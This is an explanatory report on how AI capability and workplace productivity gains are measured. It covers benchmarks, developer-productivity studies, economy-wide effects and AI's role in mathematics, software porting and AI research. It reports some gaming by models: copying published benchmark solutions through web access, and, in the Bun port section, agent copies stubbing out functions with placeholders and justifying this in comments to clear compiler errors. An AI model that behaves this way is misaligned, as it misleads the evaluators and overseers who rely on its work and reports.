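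Even with a fixed harness, repeated failures are weaker evidence than they seem that a model cannot do a task. If its attempts are independent, a model with a 14 per cent success rate will fail 20 times in a row about 5 per cent of the time. Twenty straight failures therefore cannot rule out a success rate of nearly 14 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a 1 per cent success rate takes about 300 straight failures, and the result would apply only to the harness the testers used.

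Sometimes the test is wrong. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in the original SWE-Bench Pro. In one task, the model had to list the applications on a computer. The hidden test checked for the name "Sample", but the instructions didn't say to drop the ".app" ending. No earlier system had passed. After the engineers added that instruction, all five systems they tried solved the task.

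Scores can also be too high, in which case they are not a lower bound. Before Dan and colleagues cut off internet access, one leading model copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. It still solved only 237 of those tasks when it could no longer reach the site with the solutions. Liu and Han discarded their early runs with web access because the models had downloaded the official fix in 71 per cent of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts. Both teams now block the network, and Dan and colleagues grade the main benchmark runs on a clean copy of the program so that changes hidden elsewhere don't count.

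Evaluators have to choose between comparing models fairly and finding out the most each can do. Zhang and colleagues recommend either using one published harness for every model or testing several models in several harnesses. A single harness makes models easier to compare but underrates those that work poorly with it. Starace points out that testing a model in even one other harness will often show whether its score depends heavily on the harness. Liu and Han ask evaluators to include a rerun with every difference they report.

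Reading the records of failed runs also helps. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded both whether each of 52,168 runs solved its task and whether it ended normally with a result that the test could grade. For some models, one harness solved more tasks and another finished more reliably. A run that crashed or returned no result is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability, so testers can fix the fault and try again. If a model still fails after they have fixed such faults, tried other harnesses and raised the budget, they have better reason to think the task is beyond it, at least with known methods.

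## From ability to output at work

A model in a good harness may be able to do a job, but a company using it gains only if the work changes. For example, an insurance company that wants AI to help with claims has to give its staff accounts and permission to load customers' files. Someone has to realise that the system can draft decisions as well as correct their spelling, and then trust it with a whole claim. Someone else has to check the draft, and the payments department has to keep up with the faster decisions. If the number of claims stays the same, faster drafting saves staff time but brings in no new business.

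The company can lose part of the gain at each of these steps. Researchers have measured the later steps mostly in software, where every change leaves a record. Most of the figures for the earlier steps come from OpenAI.

### What OpenAI's usage figures measure

According to OpenAI's January 2026 report, a subscriber at the 95th percentile on ChatGPT's $20-a-month Plus plan uses seven times as many reasoning tokens, which a model writes while working out its answer, as the median Plus subscriber. The heavy user uses almost three times as many per message, so must also send more than twice as many messages. OpenAI's staff use, on average, 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the median Plus subscriber. A few people who use the system all day can raise that average a lot, but it also leaves out the coding tools that OpenAI's engineers mostly use.

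Tokens measure how much work the model did, and someone who used fewer because their questions were easier may have missed nothing. Extra reasoning also brings diminishing returns. Nobody has tested whether these users gain as much from it as models did on FrontierMath, but if they do, tripling the tokens per message would add about 6 percentage points to the model's accuracy.

Heavier use could also be worth a lot to OpenAI. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* mentions reports that the company was considering plans costing up to $20,000 a month, and few customers would pay that without expecting to use the models far more heavily.

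Features that people have never opened are better evidence of unused ability. Among active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies, 19 per cent had never used data analysis, 14 per cent reasoning and 12 per cent search, according to figures OpenAI took from a 2025 report. Some of these people had no data to analyse, so the share who missed out on something useful is smaller. Each feature had been tried by more than four-fifths of users, which suggests that most of the use gap comes from how people use the features.

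OpenAI's later figures show a widening gap between its heaviest business users and others. Diario TI's *OpenAI detecta una brecha creciente en el uso empresarial de agentes* (2026) reports that in June 2026, the tenth of business customers with the most output per user generated 8.3 times as many tokens per user as companies in the middle, up from 2.6 times in January. Much of that increase may come from agents, which generate many tokens during long jobs. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, produced 64 per cent of these customers' output tokens that month. A company that moves one job from chat to an agent can generate many times more tokens without getting more done, and OpenAI acknowledges that longer answers aren't necessarily more useful.

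Typical business users are also shifting towards OpenAI's large reasoning models. The company's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that between April and November 2026, weekly requests to these models rose 3.5-fold per active business user, while requests of all kinds rose 1.4-fold. OpenAI's economists also checked whether use of a new model grows most where the model has improved most. Across 19 kinds of department, the correlation between GPT-5.6's gains on a test of office tasks and the growth in use was 0.34, so the gains account for about 12 per cent (0.34 squared) of the variation in growth. With only 19 departments, unrelated quantities would show a correlation that strong about 15 per cent of the time. Test scores are therefore weak evidence of where people will take up a new model.

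AI use can vary widely even among experts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median OpenAI researcher's use of AI in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, and the 90th percentile at $23,000. These researchers have the best access to the models and know what they can do, so some of the tenfold difference must come from the kind of work they do. The same is probably true of the sevenfold difference among subscribers.

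### Choosing work and handing it over

Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, thinks many employees give AI tasks of the wrong size. In Semafor's *AI’s challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026), he says some people use a chatbot as a search engine and others ask it to solve billion-dollar problems. The most useful tasks are in between, such as matching a month's invoices to payments and listing the mismatches. Finding them requires knowing both the job and the model, and the model keeps changing.

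OpenAI's 2025 survey of 9,000 workers seems to show the value of using AI for more types of task. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims generative AI saves knowledge workers 40 to 80 minutes* reports that ChatGPT Enterprise users said they saved 40 to 60 minutes on each day they used it, or about 8 to 12 per cent of an eight-hour day. People who used AI for about seven types of task reported saving five times as much time as people who used it for four.

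Training the second group in three more types of task would not necessarily multiply their savings by five, because the two groups may have different kinds of jobs. An analyst whose job is full of suitable tasks will both try more of them and save more time, whereas a receptionist might take the same course and find little use for it. The workers also estimated the savings themselves, and all of them worked for paying OpenAI customers.

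Delegating a whole job takes more preparation than asking a question, because an agent needs the company's instructions and access to its systems. According to Diario TI, in the companies that used AI most heavily, 21 per cent of weekly users had connected plug-ins and 19 per cent used reusable skills, which are saved instructions for a recurring task. In companies with mid-level use, the figures were 9 and 3 per cent.

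The people with the authority to reorganise work may be the least familiar with the tools. In another OpenAI study, covered in La Opinión's *OpenAI revela quiénes usan más ChatGPT en el trabajo*, executives were among the lightest users and early-career employees were among the heaviest. A junior analyst can speed up a weekly report, but usually can't decide that the company no longer needs it. Output tokens in ChatGPT Enterprise rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, according to the same study, and about half of that growth came from heavier use at companies that already had the product.

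### A company that told its programmers to double their output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target: to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09.

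AI may not have caused all of that. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose use had stayed the same in those months. In their main estimate, AI had raised output by 46 per cent by April 2026. Developers gained about 12 per cent when they started and the rest as they used the tools more. The size of the effect is uncertain. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14 to 18 per cent, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows with use.

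The evidence suggests that people did not split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, although a target like this gives them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the additional ones were more often new features and bug fixes. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The age of the code mattered more than the seniority of the engineer. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44 per cent in projects started since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller gain could have been chance. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so the code's age may not be the cause of the difference. The researchers regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry. Most companies have a lot of old code, and few are as enthusiastic about AI tools as this one, which put no limit on spending on them. By April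 2026 it was paying $856 a month per developer for Claude Code alone, or about $19 per pull request.

The number of pull requests across the company tripled, while the number of people reviewing them rose by half. AI reviewers took over much of the work:

| Share of pull requests | Before (per cent) | April 2026 (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 68 |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19 | 84 |
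| Given a written comment by a person | 39 | 21 |

People commented on a smaller share of pull requests than before. To keep the share the same, they would have had to comment on nearly twice as many as they did. If the company had kept the old standard, the time needed for human review would have limited its gain, as Amdahl's law predicts, so part of the increase in output came from checking less.

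Whether that was worthwhile depends on the mistakes that got through. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That share reflects features that break and are quickly removed, but not security holes that nobody has found or working code that no one will understand in two years.

Human review is also less common in public AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the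 review rate fell below 30 per cent, though it was already only about 50 per cent before coding agents came into use.

### From code to products

Merged code is still some way from a product that someone uses. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the gain survives each stage. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Since so many programmers now use AI, they matched each new user with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. These are the changes after developers had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them, and agents that work alone:

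| Measure of output | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for use) | 1.3 |

The study is not a randomised experiment, so a developer might adopt an agent just when a busy project begins. Demirer and colleagues found no sign that adopters were speeding up beforehand, and as a check they ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. A general burst of activity also would not easily explain such a steep decline from the top of the table to the bottom.

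Their explanation is that people remain the weak link in later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the human work that follows it. The effect is easiest to see in a simplified version of one stage. If A is the code coming in, H is the human effort spent on it, and both start at 1 and matter equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives an output of

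Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent. Unlimited code raises it by only 26 per cent if human effort stays the same. A company can do better by moving people from writing code to reviewing and testing it, which the simplified version leaves out.

Release counts may understate the gain, because a team that releases monthly can put twice as many improvements into each version without releasing more often. However, data on how much people use new software are no more encouraging. Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps fail to attract even a modest number of users.

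The extra apps may be poor, people may need time to discover them, or people may have little attention left for even a good one. Something similar seems to have happened in publishing, where a study that Demirer and colleagues cite found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. These limits matter less for software made for internal use. A warehouse owner who writes a stock-control program for the business needs no customers for it, and the benefit would not show up in app stores or most public data.

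### Trials with and without AI

A randomised trial avoids most doubts about who chooses to use AI and when. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 experienced developers could use AI on a random selection of their 246 tasks. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent. The trial is now mainly of historical interest, but it still shows that people can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them.

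METR began another trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why it did not settle whether AI saves developers time. For the ten developers who had been in the original trial, tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For developers new to the study, tasks took 4 per cent less time, and the interval again included zero.

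The true savings were probably larger, because many of the developers who expected the most from AI refused to take part, which would have meant doing half of their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent told METR that they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers lost less money by refusing. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken.

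After its experiment ran into trouble, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. The difference makes sense if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needed it. The leverage that matters to an owner is closer to the gain in value than to the gain in speed.

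METR doubts even the lower figures. Its own staff, who know about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR was able to examine the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

People may more readily accept a study that compares a newer model with an older one, because nobody has to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This small pilot on one task shows that better models still help people who already have good ones,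 but it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

Outside software, Demirer and colleagues report that most studies of customer support, law, consulting and writing find gains of 15 to 50 per cent. Most of those studies tested chatbots and other early tools, and there is very little controlled evidence on agents in such work. Gains also vary between workers. In a 2023 writing experiment by Noy and Zhang, which He and colleagues review, the gains went mainly to less experienced people. In a field experiment, consultants performed worse when they used AI on tasks beyond its abilities.

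Programming may reward experience more. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of 30 million contributions by about 160,000 developers, in which beginners used AI most and experienced programmers gained from it. A plausible reason is that it takes an expert to notice that a program will fail when two people save a file at once, whereas anyone can tell whether a letter to a customer reads well. The pattern does not hold everywhere, though, as He and colleagues found similar gains at most levels of seniority.

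### Whether institutions set the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the steps after invention to determine how fast AI changes the world. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but took time to spread. They believe that benefits and risks come mainly from putting AI to use, so their argument holds however fast researchers improve AI methods.

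Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that safety concerns slow the adoption of AI. They had listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Organisations have good reasons to be slow. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Regulators add further checks, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to remain slow wherever mistakes are costly.

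Some knowledge comes only from experience in the real world. A program can play millions of chess games against itself in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because their makers could not risk crashes to learn faster. New drugs and economic policies need trials on people, and societies will not allow unlimited experiments.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most aggressive users set the speed of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious ones. A hospital that bought a sepsis predictor had to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its doctors, while a doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT just types in the case. The group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another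 in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

One reply to the argument about learning from experience is that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so if self-driving cars needed two decades, it was because AI learned inefficiently, and future systems may do better. This answers only part of the argument. Even if a new kind of driver learned quickly, the company that built it would still have to show that it was safe over many miles. A teenager's driving test takes less than an hour because examiners already know what human drivers are like.

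The group mainly disagrees about whose use of AI matters. It expects that within two to ten years, AI companies will begin a cycle of using AI to improve their own models. This cycle would produce systems powerful enough to overcome the remaining obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape. AI companies are lightly regulated and skilled at using AI, so slow adoption by hospitals would hardly affect them.

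Some of the dispute is about the difference between how many people use AI and how much they use it. A doctor who asks ChatGPT one question a month counts as a user in a survey. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that in August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since an official could get a whole tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. This is a fair point about influence, but output in most jobs depends more on the routine work that fills the day.

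Later evidence partly supports each side. The software company that He and colleagues studied had money, enthusiasm and a target, but still needed ten months to double its count of pull requests, with little clear effect on old code. Ten months is nevertheless very fast compared with the decades that earlier technologies took. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), reports that adoption was growing rapidly in mid-2026, although most companies used AI lightly or not at all. A forecast for hospitals or local government should therefore start from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since a few eager users cannot change how the whole institution works. Their argument is a weaker guide for AI companies, because the people who build a new model can start using it the same day.

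### Investment and productivity in the whole economy

AI could raise a country's output through spending on data centres or through more productive work, and people often confuse the two. Data centres count as investment when companies build them, whether or not the computers inside ever help anyone work faster. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, although they made up 4 per cent of the economy. He did not think growth would have been close to zero without the boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and other industries would have grown more (Fortune, 2025).

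Furman's newer estimate, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), is far smaller. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to simulate what would have happened without the surge in data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, the surge had raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent. Spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by an amount equal to 1.3 per cent of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imports, which add to other countries' output. The boom in AI companies' shares also made people richer and more willing to spend, and the two effects together had raised GDP by about 0.6 per cent.

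Neither figure includes any gain in productivity. Furman believes a small gain is beginning to appear, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues also find small effects so far. American productivity has grown faster in recent years, but they trace most of the improvement to causes that predate generative AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the improvement disappears after adjusting for working hours, or for how intensively companies use the workers and machines they already have.

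Small national effects are compatible with large gains in particular jobs. Suppose programmers produce 2 per cent of a country's output and AI makes them half as productive again. National output rises by 1 per cent, and by less if much of the new software goes unused. A similar calculation works for all jobs together:

rise in productivity ≈ share of working hours that involve AI × share of time saved in those hours

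Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that AI raised output by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent in 2024, which implies that it saved about a quarter of the time in the hours when people used it. At that rate, a 5 per cent rise would require people to use AI in a fifth of all working hours and to spend the time saved on equally useful work.

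## What AI tools add to mathematics, software and AI research

AI has had little visible effect on national productivity so far, but in a few fields it has done in days what would have taken people years. The most striking cases are in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many of the answers. AI research at one leading company has also sped up, although only part of that work is easy to check.

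Automatic checking matters because it saves the experts' time. Suppose one attempt in 200 solves a problem, and an expert needs an hour to judge each attempt. Without a checker, the expert reads for about 200 hours per solution. If a program rejects every wrong attempt, the expert reads only the right one. More generally, if an attempt succeeds with probability p, takes r hours to read, and the checker accepts all right attempts and a share f of wrong ones, the human time per solution is

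r × (1 + f × (1 − p)/p)

If a checker lets through 1 per cent of the wrong attempts, the expert's time rises from one hour to about three. The owner still pays for the failed attempts, but most of that cost is for computation.

### Mathematics

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered million-dollar prizes. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. The proof shows that, under a smooth outside force, the equations can produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If they all ran the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about a century of running day and night. No team of people could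 have read all their work, but a computer checked the finished proof.

A proof checker such as Lean needs the theorem and every step of the proof to be written in a formal language. It then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It can't check whether the formal theorem matches the question mathematicians meant to ask, so people still have to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

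People had also supplied a precise question, nearly two centuries of theory about the equations, and the checking software. They may have supplied the method too. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI started using that method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and 16 times the rate of the best previous year, when four were resolved. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a smaller share of AI results (a fifth) than of human results over the past decade (a quarter), even though a computer can search for counterexamples.

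The count covers famous problems, which AI companies have good reason to try first, so it is weaker evidence about ordinary mathematics. In August, METR (2026) thought that mathematical discovery had probably accelerated but found this hard to measure. The number of new papers had doubled in some areas in less than a year, but their value was difficult to judge.

Reports of success also leave out the failures. This summer OpenAI announced solutions to ten mathematics problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. OpenAI estimated that finding the solutions took roughly $2,000 worth of tokens (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated the proofs into formal language. The programmer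 Simon Willison (2026) takes the $2,000 to be the cost of each problem, and points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI guesses that the model solved at most 1 to 5 per cent of the problems OpenAI tried. At $2,000 per problem, each solution would then have cost at least $40,000 to $200,000, including the failures. That is far more than the advertised figure, but still modest for a result that mathematicians had been unable to reach for ten years. OpenAI had solved one of the Millennium problems, which include Navier–Stokes, by September, although the commenter says its earlier attempts at them had failed.

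Someone also has to prepare the questions. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, some of them ambiguous. Thomas Bloom collected them on a website and worked out the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved", but some had been solved years earlier and nobody had updated the list. An AI system that finds an old proof in an obscure journal saves mathematicians time, but it hasn't discovered anything new.

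### Moving a large program to another language

Programmers can also check some of their work automatically, by running tests. Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, has a test suite with more than a million checks. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, relied on them when he moved Bun's 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. The tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could work on both versions.

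The work took 11 days and went roughly like this:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's code in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a written guide.
2. He tried the method on three of the 1,448 files.
3. Claude translated the rest. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code, two looked for mistakes, and another made the corrections. The reviewing copies saw only the changes and none of the writer's reasoning.
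4. Up to 64 copies worked at once through about 16,000 errors reported by the compiler, the program that turns Rust code into a working program.
5. They ran the tests and fixed the failures until everything passed on six combinations of operating system and processor.

Sumner mostly corrected the process rather than the code. Early on, copies of Claude were undoing each other's work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, some of them removed compiler errors by replacing functions with empty placeholders and writing long comments to justify this. He told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. He also read a lot of the code and confirmed that the tests were really running before he accepted the new version.

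Sumner thinks the port would have taken three engineers a year by hand, or about 750 days of work. One engineer doing it in 11 days would be a leverage of nearly 70. The computation came to about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner is not a neutral judge, because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used one of its unreleased models. The 11 days also exclude later work, including 11 rounds of security review. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, began using the new version on 17 June, five weeks after Sumner accepted it.

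The port also did not save three engineers' salaries, because without AI Sumner would never have attempted it. He would have kept fixing memory errors one at a time. The gain in speed on such a job can be much larger than the gain in value, as METR also found in its survey. But users did benefit, because the new version fixed 128 bugs and cut the memory needed to build the same project 2,000 times in a row from 6.7 gigabytes to about 0.6. Willison confirmed that the new version was in wide use by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside Claude Code.

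Tests are weaker evidence than proofs because they cover only the cases someone thought of. The port introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One involved a line that both checked a result and updated a list. Rust leaves such checks out of the version it prepares for users, so the list was not updated there, and a feature that had worked for the developers broke for users.

A port is also unusually easy to check, since the old program shows what the new one should do. An engineer adding a feature to an old billing system has no finished version to compare it with, and often has few tests. The company that He and colleagues studied saw a gain of only about 12 per cent in its older projects.

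Machines can also often confirm security flaws, by making the program fail. METR reports that AI was credited with finding most of the extra flaws disclosed in 2026 in cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used pieces of internet software. For Firefox and Microsoft products, AI accounted for only a small share of the increase. Databases of flaws that attackers have exploited grew much more slowly than databases of known flaws. Many of the new flaws may be of little use to attackers, or programmers may have fixed them in time.

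### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI companies use their models to help develop the next ones. To find out how much this helps, METR spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, examining internal data at Anthropic. It looked at benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computation used in training, and staff surveys. It also held about 15 interviews.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

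METR ruled out training computation as the cause of the acceleration because it had not been growing any faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the rate without the added AI help would have been about 1.2. AI would then have made Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast.

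Staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls, people using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The figure was twice what they had said a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people answered quickly and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Even if the 12-fold gain were real for tasks that make up about 40 per cent of the work, the overall speed-up would be 1.6-fold under Amdahl's law.

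The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how fast the models are improving at everything else. METR also warns that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Some of the acceleration may come from the change in training that produced reasoning models, rather than from AI doing research. On three of four measures, Epoch AI found that reasoning models had improved two to three times as fast as earlier ones, when developers were also using more reinforcement learning and inference compute. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, more than halfway through METR's earlier period.

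Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that it makes METR's work harder to check, but said the removed details could help other companies go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but found it hard to say by how much.

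### Why Google DeepMind saw no speed-up

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. According to Decrypt, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company credited this to more computation and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the recent gains (The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

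The 88 per cent figure is consistent with METR's findings. People direct most of the research at Anthropic too, and METR heard that the acceleration came mainly from AI assistants, with few fully autonomous contributions.

The companies also measured different models with different indices. Anthropic's result depends heavily on its newest models, which the public cannot use. From the earlier data alone, the company had estimated an acceleration of about 1.7. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that the public models alone could be read as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. If Google's strongest models came later, or helped its researchers less, its index could have stayed on trend while Anthropic's rose above trend.

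Kavukcuoglu's remark can also fit with steady progress. Research tends to get harder as people use up the easier ideas. If the next improvement takes 40 per cent more work than the last and AI makes researchers 40 per cent faster, progress continues at the old rate. In that case, AI is a major factor, because progress would slow down without it, but the index shows no acceleration. AI may also have become more useful to Google between the October report and the interview.

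### Choosing which experiments to run

AI researchers have to decide which experiments are worth the computation, and *TasteVal*, by Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn, measures how well models do this. It has eight research problems, such as how to select training data. The model being tested proposes an experiment, and a second AI system, the same in every run, writes the code and reports the result. The model can keep proposing experiments until it has used 40 hours on one H100, a chip for training AI.

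Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and gave them the same budget and the same AI system to run the experiments. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. For each problem, the benchmark compares the model with the best expert attempt. If the expert needed 40 hours of computation to reach a score and the model reached the same score in 20, the model was twice as efficient.

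By this measure Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, while the experts' runs cost $9,123, mostly because of the experts' pay. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration.

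None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained an invented component. The models mostly adjusted or combined methods from the literature. The experts invented nothing either, so this doesn't show that models are less original than people. Forty hours on one chip may not be enough for a new idea to improve results.

The strongest experts were better at ruling out chance improvements. They first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. Real research also often lacks a clear score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With so few problems, the drop could be chance, and the experts had been able to see their scores.

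The benchmark also gives every model its problem, so it doesn't test how well models choose problems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to testing this by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for agreement among the researchers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains well behind them at choosing goals.

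### How experiments limit the speed-up

If AI makes 80 per cent of research work ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole speeds up by

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) = 1 / 0.28, or about 3.6 times

A project that took 100 days now takes 28, and 20 of those are work that AI hasn't touched.

The gain is smaller if part of the 80 per cent is spent waiting for experiments. A training run that needs four days on the available chips takes four days however quickly an AI system writes the code. If training runs took 40 of the original 100 days, AI would shorten only the other 40 of the 80 days, to 4. The project would take 20 + 40 + 4 = 64 days, a speed-up of less than 1.6 times.

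Running more experiments at once would help, but a company has a limited number of chips. If it has a million chip-hours a month and a useful experiment takes 1,000, it can run 1,000 experiments a month, even if its AI systems propose a million. Choosing better experiments then matters more than coding faster. If AI got the same results with 2.3 times less computation, as in *TasteVal*, the 40 days of training runs would shrink to about 17. The whole project would take 41 days, 2.4 times as fast as without AI.

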